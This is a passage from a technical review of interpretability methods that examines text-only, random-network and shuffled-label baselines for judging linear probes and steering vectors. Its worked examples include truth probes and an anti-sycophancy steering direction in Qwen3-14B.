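Here $\hat T_O$ and $\hat T_I$ are the best possible predictions of the target from $O$ and from $I$, $F$ is the floor and $C$ is the ceiling. The difference between them, $C-F$, is the headroom. Because the model computes its activations from $I$, no probe can exceed the ceiling. A probe with score $S$ recovers the following share of the headroom:

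$$\frac{S-F}{C-F}.$$

As an example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the coordinates of places around the world from activations in Llama-2. In the largest model the probe explained 0.91 of the variance. A classifier that saw only sequences of two to four letters from each name explained 0.61, presumably because spelling hints at language and region. With the ceiling set to 1, the normalized score is

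$$\frac{0.91-0.61}{1-0.61}=\frac{0.30}{0.39}\approx 0.77 .$$

The probe recovers about 77 percent of what spelling leaves unexplained.

The result is approximate because nobody knows the true ceiling or the best possible text classifier. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive score, and a better text classifier would lower it further by raising the floor.

The floor and the model start from the same text, so in principle they have the same information about the target. For example, a place name is enough to identify the location for anyone who knows geography. The floor and the model differ in how much a simple classifier can learn from the probe's training examples. Headroom, the probe's score above the floor, therefore measures what the model adds through knowledge from its training or computation on the input.

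Raw scores from different datasets can mislead for the same reason. In a controlled test, *How High Is 0.6?* used transformers trained to pool the results of several noisy studies. When the data shifted so that noise dominated, the probe's score for one quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom that the probe recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the representation was about as good as before, and the score fell because the data had become less informative.

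### Which published probes exceed the text

The same paper reports text-only baselines for four well-known sets of probe results. In the table, scores for places are the share of variance explained, and all other scores are accuracies.

| Target | Text floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
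| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gender of a role-played user | 0.92 | 0.94 | too little headroom to interpret |

In the two Othello rows, the baseline uses a record of who placed a disc on each square and when, ignoring the rule that later moves flip discs. It predicts color better than the linear probe does, so the probe's accuracy on color is no evidence that the network tracks the board. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" is far more accurate than the baseline, so the network must have computed the flips.

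The truth results divide similarly. For most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the wording of a statement predicts its truth little better than chance. The exceptions are two sets of number comparisons, where the floor reaches 0.99 for "X is larger than Y" and 0.97 for "X is smaller than Y". A statement that begins "ninety is larger than" is probably true whatever follows, and a text classifier can learn this without comparing any numbers. High probe accuracy within these two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

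A text classifier trained on both number datasets and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations scored 0.49, which is chance. The published probes for Llama-2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97 on this test. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the text classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Wording cannot explain the probes' scores, so the activations must contain something that true number comparisons and true translations have in common.

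Testing transfer can also reveal that a probe relied on wording. A text classifier trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, because a high first number now makes a statement false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07, almost as inverted as the text classifier, and the larger model's probe scored 0.55. Training on both kinds of comparison removes the cue, because a high first number points to opposite answers in the two kinds.

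Chance-level accuracy from the text classifier rules out only shared wording as an explanation for the probes' transfer. Number comparisons and translations have almost no vocabulary in common, so the classifier could learn little from one that applied to the other. The probes could still be detecting some other property that true statements share, such as how expected they are.

The probes for user attributes do worst against the text baseline. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Text classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, and every probe score lies within the text baseline's 95 percent interval.

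The text-only baselines are high because of how the conversations were generated. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given attribute and wrote that attribute into the users' messages. Those messages alone gave equally high baselines. Text classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 when tested on Llama-2-Chat's, so part of the cue was the style of the model that wrote the text. The model under study may well represent its users, but these conversations can't be used to show that. Synthetic stories written to express a concept carry the same risk.

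### Networks with random weights

A text-only baseline doesn't use the network. Another baseline keeps the architecture and the input but gives the network random weights, which shows how much of a probe's score depends on training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience demonstration in 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis reported regions that responded. The equivalent for language models is to run a full analysis on a network that has learned nothing. The paper trains the same kind of probe on $B$ random copies of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one:

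$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network, and $T_b$ is its score on random copy $b$. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

The first test used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. However, their results on the trained network could not be distinguished from those on the random networks at any layer, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Part-of-speech probes did better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers.

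Random networks do this well because they pass on much of their input. Different words still produce different vectors, and averaging those vectors over a review preserves much information about which words it contains. The paper warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already available from the identity of each word, so the fair measure of the model's contribution is its improvement over the random network. The sentiment result also doesn't establish what other models add, since the gap of 0.14 over word counts came from newer models.

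The choice of which weights to randomize determines what the baseline tests. In a third test, on the coordinates of places in the small model Pythia-160m, the paper kept the learned token vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 0.45 of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. So most of the location information that could be read linearly from this model was already in its token vectors, before any layer had combined the tokens of a name.

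### Random features and reverse predictivity

Theory gives a reason to expect good probe scores from random networks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the classical result that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of the input, such as cosines with random frequencies, can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A linear probe is such a weighted sum, so a wide enough random network will support an accurate probe for almost any smooth target.

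In their simulation, 256 random cosine functions scramble two hidden numbers between −1 and 1 to produce each input to a small network. With only about 100 units, an untrained network lets a linear probe recover both numbers almost perfectly, as well as a network trained for that purpose does.

To tell the two networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues run the prediction the other way and ask how much of the activation the hidden numbers explain. With $h$ for the activation and $z$ for the concept or concepts, reverse predictivity is

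$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-Wz-b\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}h\rVert^2},$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offset that fit best. It is the share of all the variance in the activations that follows the concept linearly.

Suppose an activation is $(z, f)$, where the concept $z$ has variance 1 and an unrelated feature $f$ has variance 9. A probe recovers $z$ from the activation without error, so ordinary (forward) predictivity is 1. But $z$ explains only 1 of the 10 units of variance in the activation, so reverse predictivity is 0.1. The most that any single number could explain is the first principal component's share, which here is 0.9. The concept therefore explains about 11 percent of that maximum.

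In the simulation with 1,024 units, forward predictivity was about 1 for every network, while reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.78 for a trained one. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the trained network's reverse predictivity to 0.99. Training a network to output the two numbers therefore made them the main content of its activations only when weight decay was added.

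Kutluozen and colleagues also tested real networks, but only vision models. On drawn scenes with known object positions, probes on DINOv3 explained 88% of the variance in position. Probes on the same architecture with random weights explained 33%, or 66% with better tuning of the probe. Random features therefore did not match trained ones at this model's 768 dimensions, which is evidence against applying the theoretical argument directly to real networks.

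Reverse predictivity on these scenes was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the two drawing styles, these values were 35 and 5 percent of the ceiling, respectively. On two standard sets of images of simple objects, however, the trained model decoded the factors better but had lower reverse predictivity than its random version. Among three sizes of DINOv3, forward predictivity rose from 0.86 in the smallest to 0.91 in the largest, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

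For a concept such as honesty, reverse predictivity would probably be low on ordinary text, because a language model represents many other things. A low value would be evidence against honesty being one of the main axes of the representation, but not against the activations containing it. On templated contrastive prompts, the value could be high even if honesty is not a main axis, because those prompts vary in little besides the concept and its wording, so the label would explain much of the remaining variance.

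### Predicting linear relations without the relation

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained model but removes the concept. It comes from research on factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single matrix and offset can turn the activation for "France" into one that yields "Paris", and do the same for other countries. Researchers call this map a linear relational embedding, and they measure its faithfulness, or how often its output matches the model's own answer.

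*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B of 87.5 percent for the capitals of countries and 7.5 percent for the fathers of people. One could conclude from this difference that the capital relation is linear and the father relation is not.

They then built a score that uses no information about the relation. They placed each name in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For a name such as "France", they used other entities of the same type, in this case other countries, to estimate how small changes in a name's activation alter the model's final activation. They then applied that estimate to the activation for "France" to rank every token in the vocabulary. A relation scores high if the model's answers tend to rank near the top.

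Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of entity was left out. It rose to 0.78 after Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how common the answer tokens are and how many subjects share each answer. Linear decoding of capitals thus appears to work largely because "Paris" is already prominent in the activation for "France" before anyone asks about capitals, and the relation itself may contribute little.

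The relations that fit worst show how the dataset affects faithfulness. Faithfulness was far higher than the score predicted for the gender of a first name, which has only two possible answers. It was also higher than predicted for people's universities, where the model's answer began with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people. For fathers and mothers, with hundreds of possible answers and hardly any repeats, faithfulness was far lower than predicted. So a small set of answers makes a relation look more linear, just as two-class labels make a concept look one-dimensional.

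The neutral score shows that a linear map named after a relation may depend on something more general. It cannot show that the structure comes from the test data, because computing it still requires the trained model. The exact faithfulness figures are also somewhat optimistic, since Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and scaling for each map using the same subjects they scored.

### Linear structure from the training corpus

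Linear structure can come from the extraction dataset, which is the few hundred or few thousand prompts a researcher uses to find a direction, or from the model's training corpus. If it comes only from the extraction dataset, it changes when the researcher changes the prompts. Structure learned from the corpus is in the model's weights, so it is a real property of the model regardless of which prompts are used to find it.

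How often a relation's facts appear in the training corpus strongly predicts whether the relation is linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects such as "France" and "Paris" occur together in the training text of open models. They compared these counts with how often a linear edit to the subject's activation could change the model's answer to a chosen alternative, and found a correlation of 0.82. Edits worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B.

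In the OLMo models, the threshold held both early and late in training, so linearity was more closely related to how often the facts appeared in training than to the model's general ability. A model can also recall facts that it does not store linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but linear edits worked for only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

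Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how counts of words can produce geometry. They study word embedding models such as word2vec, simple predecessors of language models that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. The relevant statistic for words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

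$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that both occur in the same stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The word vectors that these models learn are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

An invented example with the four seasons shows what follows. Suppose the statistic is 1.5 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

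$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1.5&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1.5&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), has the same value for every season, so centring removes it. The next two, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have the eigenvalue 1.5. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the only input was how often the words occur together.

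The example works because the statistic depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues found the same regularity for months and years in real text. They derived from this that months form a circle, that historical years form a curved line, and that linear probes can recover dates and places. The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

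The circle of months remained even after all direct co-occurrences of two months were removed from the statistics. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also vary with the season, and the months' associations with these words are enough to put them in order. The geometry thus reflects a pattern across much of the vocabulary, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a few phrases.

Binary concepts, the kind that contrastive datasets target, can arise in the same way. Karkada and colleagues build on Korchinski and colleagues (2025), who showed that if an attribute such as gender influences which words occur together, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". A model that only summarizes word counts can therefore have consistent pair differences.

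Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to categories. Words that are close in a taxonomy, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than distant ones. They prove that when words co-occur in this way, the main directions of the word vectors separate broad branches first, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones. The vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score output words showed the same pattern. Nava and Wyart argue that such geometry requires no mechanism specific to hierarchies, although other researchers had interpreted it as a sign of how a model manipulates categories.

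Language models learn directions of this kind from their corpus and may use them to compute their output. These directions can still show less about the model than their names suggest, because word2vec has much the same geometry and cannot process a sentence. Language models do go beyond word2vec in some respects. Karkada and colleagues report that when context makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

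Truth is harder to explain in this way because it belongs to whole statements, not single words. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects one falsehood can better predict the words that follow. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is modest support, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate.

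They tested the idea on small transformers with artificial sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In a share $\rho$ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reduces the loss on the last attribute by

$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. That is a full bit when half the sequences are correct and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The networks first memorized the correct attributes and later, with more training, came to separate true from false sequences along a line.

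The mathematical analysis shows how this can work in a simplified one-layer version. The subject contributes a vector for the attribute that the network has memorized for it, and the attribute that actually appears contributes the negative of its own vector. If the two attributes match, these contributions largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than if they differ. The network then rescales its activation to a fixed length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also sharpens the network's prediction of the next attribute after a true statement, so the truth signal affects its output.

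In this artificial world, however, the true attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth that real models encode as consistency with most of the training data. A direction that encodes this kind of truth could transfer from number comparisons to translations and outperform every text-only baseline, yet it would still classify a widespread misconception as true.

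## Random-direction and shuffled-label baselines for steering

If a probe beats the text floor, the activations contain information that is not evident from the wording. Steering needs another kind of baseline, because adding any sufficiently large vector to the activations changes what a model does. To attribute the change to a concept, a researcher has to show that vectors built without the concept have a smaller effect.

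### Concept vectors from random images

This problem came up early in work on image classifiers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors. A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, and trains a linear probe to separate the two sets. The probe's weights are the concept direction. The concept's score for a class, such as zebras, is the share of zebra images for which a small step along that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra".

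The paper pointed out that randomly chosen images also yield a vector. Its safeguard was to train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random images, and to use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another.

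A t-test on many repeats can be far too lenient. Suppose 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5, which is highly significant. But if vectors fitted to meaningless labels often score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a concept that scores 0.52 is unremarkable.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, used a permutation test instead. They repeatedly shuffled the labels of the concept images and refitted the vector, to see how often a vector fitted to shuffled labels scored at least as far from neutral as the real one. They tried the test on concepts and classes that should be unrelated, color for aprons and texture for great white sharks. The older method found a significant effect at every layer, a false positive rate of 100 percent. The permutation test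 had false positive rates of 5 and 13 percent, which fell to zero after a correction for multiple tests.

They had also changed how the score measures sensitivity. A further comparison, on sharks and without the correction, separates the two changes.

| Comparison used by the test | False positives, older score | False positives, new score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Vectors drawn at random | 80% | 40% |
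| Vectors from scrambled labels | 60% | 13% |

Scrambling the labels was the strictest test under both scores, but 60 percent still passed it under the older score. These rates assume that the network ignores texture when it recognizes sharks, which nobody has confirmed. Later work such as *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept vector as a random quantity that varies with the sampled images.

### What each comparison direction keeps

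Researchers who steer language models use similar comparisons, which differ in how much of the original data they retain. An isotropic random direction uses none of it. A covariance-matched direction is drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so it favors directions in which activations vary a lot. A stricter version randomly combines only the leading principal components. A random-difference direction averages the differences between unrelated activations.

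A shuffled-label direction reuses the contrastive pairs themselves. In the sign-randomized version, a coin toss decides for each pair whether its two labels change places, which amounts to flipping the sign of the pair difference:

$$v_{\text{shuf}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i d_i,\qquad \epsilon_i=\pm1 \text{ with equal probability.}$$

| Direction | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
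| Isotropic | Length | All information about the model and the data |
| Leading principal components | The few dimensions in which activations vary most | The labels and all other dimensions |
| Covariance-matched | The amount of variation in every direction | The labels and the individual prompts |
| Random-difference | Real activations and the averaging step | The matching of prompts into pairs |
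| Shuffled-label | The pairs, their wording and the fitting procedure | Which member of each pair is positive |

Small choices in how a baseline direction is constructed can make the comparison unfair. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that pushing an activation toward a second activation changed the output more than pushing it along the difference between two others. Pushing toward a second activation also subtracts part of the original, which adding a steering vector does not do. The paper therefore recommended using the difference between two other activations as the baseline.

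### Why isotropic directions are easy to beat

Rotate the coordinates so that the real steering direction is the first axis. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then just that vector's first coordinate. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

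Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and the real steering direction is typically about 0.016 in size, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. A cosine above 0.1 would occur less than once in a billion draws. Drawing more random directions hardly helps, because nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the real one.

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.002 between a random direction and a difference of means in Gemma 2 9B. The first principal component, which also uses no labels when it is fitted, had a cosine of 0.287.

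Random directions can be very weak baselines. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts on which a model failed and moved the activation halfway toward its value on the unaltered prompt. This corrected 51 percent of the answers and raised the correct answer's margin by 2.153. Isotropic random shifts of the same length raised the margin by 0.013, and random shifts exactly orthogonal to the correction changed it by −0.005. These two controls are nearly the same test, since an isotropic random shift is already almost orthogonal to the correction.

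A steering vector can outperform a random direction without being specific to its concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Qwen, the target vector had a normalized effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of the same length. Three non-random comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, so the target vector was no better than those. In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085. If the random direction had been the only comparison, the target vector would have looked specific in both models.

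A random direction can change a model's outputs even when it is nearly orthogonal to the concept direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo toward or away from outputs in a category labelled "social". A single random direction lowered the measured rate of these outputs by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. The probe-based direction still outperformed it by wide margins, but one random direction isn't enough to measure how much such effects vary.

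### Matching by length or by disturbance

A fair comparison applies every steering direction at the same strength. The simplest way is to scale all the vectors to the same length, but a model may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another of equal length.

The alternative is to match how much each vector disturbs outputs that have nothing to do with the target behavior. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(x)$ is the probability of next token $x$ without steering and $q(x)$ its probability with steering, then

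$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The divergence is zero when steering changes nothing. A divergence of 0.1 corresponds to moving two tokens from 50% probability each to about 71% and 29%. The researcher averages the divergence over neutral prompts and adjusts each direction's coefficient $c$ until the average reaches a set value, without looking at the target behavior.

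For small interventions the divergence $\kappa$ is approximately

$$\kappa\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v ,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Take two vectors of equal length, one of which has a value of $v^\top F v$ four times as large as the other. At the same coefficient it causes four times the divergence. At equal divergence, the less disruptive vector gets twice the coefficient.

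If models damp random perturbations more than perturbations along concept directions, matching the two by length makes the random perturbations too weak. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found some support for this difference in damping. They rotated activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B toward a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. Contrastive directions for wealth and gender caused larger changes than the typical isotropic direction. At every angle, the difference held for at least 63 percent of the test activations.

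Their main experiment asked whether the model also favors single concept directions over mixtures of two. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sizes of push needed to reach a fixed change along each direction alone. A push that mixes the two, with components $a$ and $b$, reaches the same change when

$$\left(\frac{a}{s_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{b}{s_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

An even mixture of two directions works as well as either direction alone when $p=2$, but needs a larger steering magnitude when $p$ is higher. The median $p$ was 2.30 for contrastive directions and close to 2 for isotropic, principal-component and random-difference directions. Contrastive directions also gave values above 2 in five other models.

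The effect is consistent but modest. With $p=2.3$ and equal sensitivities, an even mixture needs a push only about 5 percent larger. The random-difference control makes it unlikely that activation covariance explains the result, but it doesn't separate concepts from wording, because pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" repeat the same word swap and random pairs do not. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that the damping could be a general robustness that pulls unusual activations back toward familiar ones, rather than a correction specific to features.

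Random vectors can also have a larger effect than real steering vectors of the same length. In GPT-2-XL, an older model, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that a random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than a vector for anger did. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) steered models that rate text, applying vectors from one rating task to another. In one case the real vectors raised the expected rating from 3.48 to 3.82, while ten sets of random vectors of equal length all lowered it, to between 1.90 and 2.80. Matching by length can therefore favor either the real or the random vectors, which is a good reason to match by KL divergence as well.

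### An anti-sycophancy direction against 960 alternatives

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran the most detailed comparison of this kind in *STEERCHECK*. They computed a difference-of-means vector from contrastive pairs about sycophancy and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B to make the model less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. They measured the model's preference between two answers as the difference in their logits, the raw scores behind the output probabilities. Steering shifted this difference by an average of 4.23 across 128 test items.

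They then drew 320 directions from each of three families and set every coefficient so that the divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They computed each family's p-value with the formula given earlier for random networks, counting the directions that matched or beat the real one. To pass, the real direction needed a p-value below 0.01 after correcting for testing three families.

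| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | Pass |
| Eight leading principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | Pass |
| Sign-randomized pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | Fail |

The real direction narrowly failed the test against the shuffled directions. It would have passed if two shuffled directions, rather than four, had exceeded 4.23, or if the threshold had been 0.05. Luo and colleagues had set the threshold in advance and kept the negative result.

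Luo and colleagues also required steering to pass a second test, on the items it helped least. The seventh-smallest effect among the 128 items, roughly the fifth percentile, was −1.5, and it failed against all three families. They do not know how often this test would detect a real effect, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof. Reversing the direction shifted the preference by −3.90, so the effect depends on which way the vector points.

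Because the random draws were reproducible, the researchers could later compute each random direction's cosine with the real direction and compare it with the measured effect. The table gives averages for some of the groups, pooled over the three families.

| Cosine with the real direction | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
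| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 4.23 | 100% |

The isotropic directions alone had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5 percent of the real effect. Evidently, a disturbance of this strength shifts the measured preference somewhat in the intended direction regardless of its content, so zero is the wrong baseline.

A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, close to the angle between the concept shift and the wording-dominated direction in the earlier template example. Directions that far from the real one still produced nearly three quarters of its effect. A vector can evidently steer well without being close to the best available direction, so a large effect is poor evidence that a researcher has found a concept's exact direction. But the families differ in more than their cosines, so the table shows only an association, and it covers one behavior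 at one layer of one model.

Luo and colleagues also built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the measured preference, which is the direction in which a small step changes that preference most. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, raised the effect only 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27. The real direction's cosine with the gradient was just 0.15.

### Why shuffled directions resemble the original

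The cosines between the 320 isotropic directions and the real direction had a standard deviation of 0.014, as expected in about 5,000 dimensions. For the principal-component family, the standard deviation was 0.34. It would be about $1/\sqrt8\approx0.35$ if the real direction lay entirely within that family's eight components, so roughly nine tenths of the real direction's squared length must lie in them.

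The shuffled family came closest to the real direction, with a standard deviation of 0.58. A quarter of its directions had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that exceeded the real effect had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

One statistic computed from the pair differences predicts this spread. Let $u$ be the unit vector along the difference of means. The part of a shuffled direction that lies along $u$ is

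$$v_{\text{shuf}}\cdot u=\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\,(d_i\cdot u).$$

The signs are independent and average zero, so the cross terms vanish when this is squared and averaged over all possible flips. The same happens for the squared length of the whole vector:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v_{\text{shuf}}\cdot u)^2\big]=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i(d_i\cdot u)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert v_{\text{shuf}}\rVert^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2 .$$

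The squared cosine is the squared part along $u$ divided by the squared length. Replacing both by their averages and taking the square root gives the typical size of the cosine, which Luo and colleagues call $A$:

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(d_i\cdot u)^2}{\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2}} .$$

The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more of them does not by itself make shuffled directions less similar to the real one.

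The square of $A$ is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along the difference of means, so it measures how close the pair differences are to rank one. In the low-noise template example, that share was about 91 percent, which gives an $A$ of 0.95. For the Qwen3-14B pairs, $A$ was 0.61, a share of 37 percent, and the measured spread of cosines was 0.58.

Luo and colleagues checked the formula on three sets of pairs at seven layers each, all in models from the Qwen family. The spread of cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and $A$ predicted it with an average error of 0.075. The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another. Computing $A$ takes only the stored activations, so anyone who reports a shuffled-label test could also report $A$.

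### Two readings of a failed test

In the extreme case, all 100 pair differences equal the same vector $d$, so the difference of means is also $d$. A shuffled direction is $d$ times the average of 100 random signs, typically about $0.1\,d$ or $-0.1\,d$. Matching the vectors by length or by KL divergence scales the shuffled directions back up, so about half of them become identical to the real one. The real direction then fails the shuffled-label test with a p-value near 0.5, even though the pairs agree perfectly.

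If a concept direction steers no better than shuffled-label directions, the labels may contribute little to steering, or the pair differences may be so close to rank one that flipping their signs barely changes the direction. In the second case, the concept direction can still be good. Pfau and colleagues treated near-rank-one differences as a requirement for a concept vector to work. They measured how accurately a rank-one matrix approximates the changes in activation when one property of an image changes. Accuracy was 24 to 44 percent for clothing textures and 37 to 84 percent for image contrast. Their vectors also predicted the network's sensitivity better for contrast, ordering 92 percent of image pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for texture.

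The p-value of the shuffled-label test is correct if both members of a pair are equally likely to be the positive one when there is no real association, and Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the test is invalid. A high $A$ limits which alternatives the test can distinguish from the real direction.

Comparing the vectors before rescaling would recover some of the information the test loses. In the extreme case, the real average is about ten times as long as a typical shuffled one, which is strong evidence that the pair differences point in a similar direction but doesn't show what they have in common. In the anti-sycophancy pairs, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Every pair difference therefore contains the shift from "Yes" to "No", and a shuffled direction keeps part of that shift, either as it was or reversed. The shuffled directions would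 resemble the real one whether the shared difference is resistance to flattery or only a preference for the word "No".

### Directions that passed

To check whether any direction could pass the test, Luo and colleagues later applied the whole procedure to behaviors with a more obvious target, using 512 test items and 999 directions per family. A direction for continuing English text in French passed every part in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B.

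The shuffled directions in these controls used a different design, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. This cancels any shift that all pairs share equally, whereas choosing signs by independent coin tosses leaves a remainder that rescaling enlarges. The balanced design should therefore be easier to beat when the pairs have much in common, and the French result does not show that the anti-sycophancy direction would have passed under the same conditions. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that let the odds of a positive sign differ slightly from even.

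Luo and colleagues also tested anti-sycophancy steering on new factual statements, using directions built from separate data. They steered one selected layer in each of Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B. The shift in preference carried over only in Qwen, and steering did not improve the accuracy of the chosen answers in any of the three models. A further test on 64 facts used one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. In Qwen and DeepSeek, with two ways of scoring answers, steering always helped the correct answer when the user was wrong. It also hurt the correct answer when the user was right in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, which suggests a general tendency to contradict the user.

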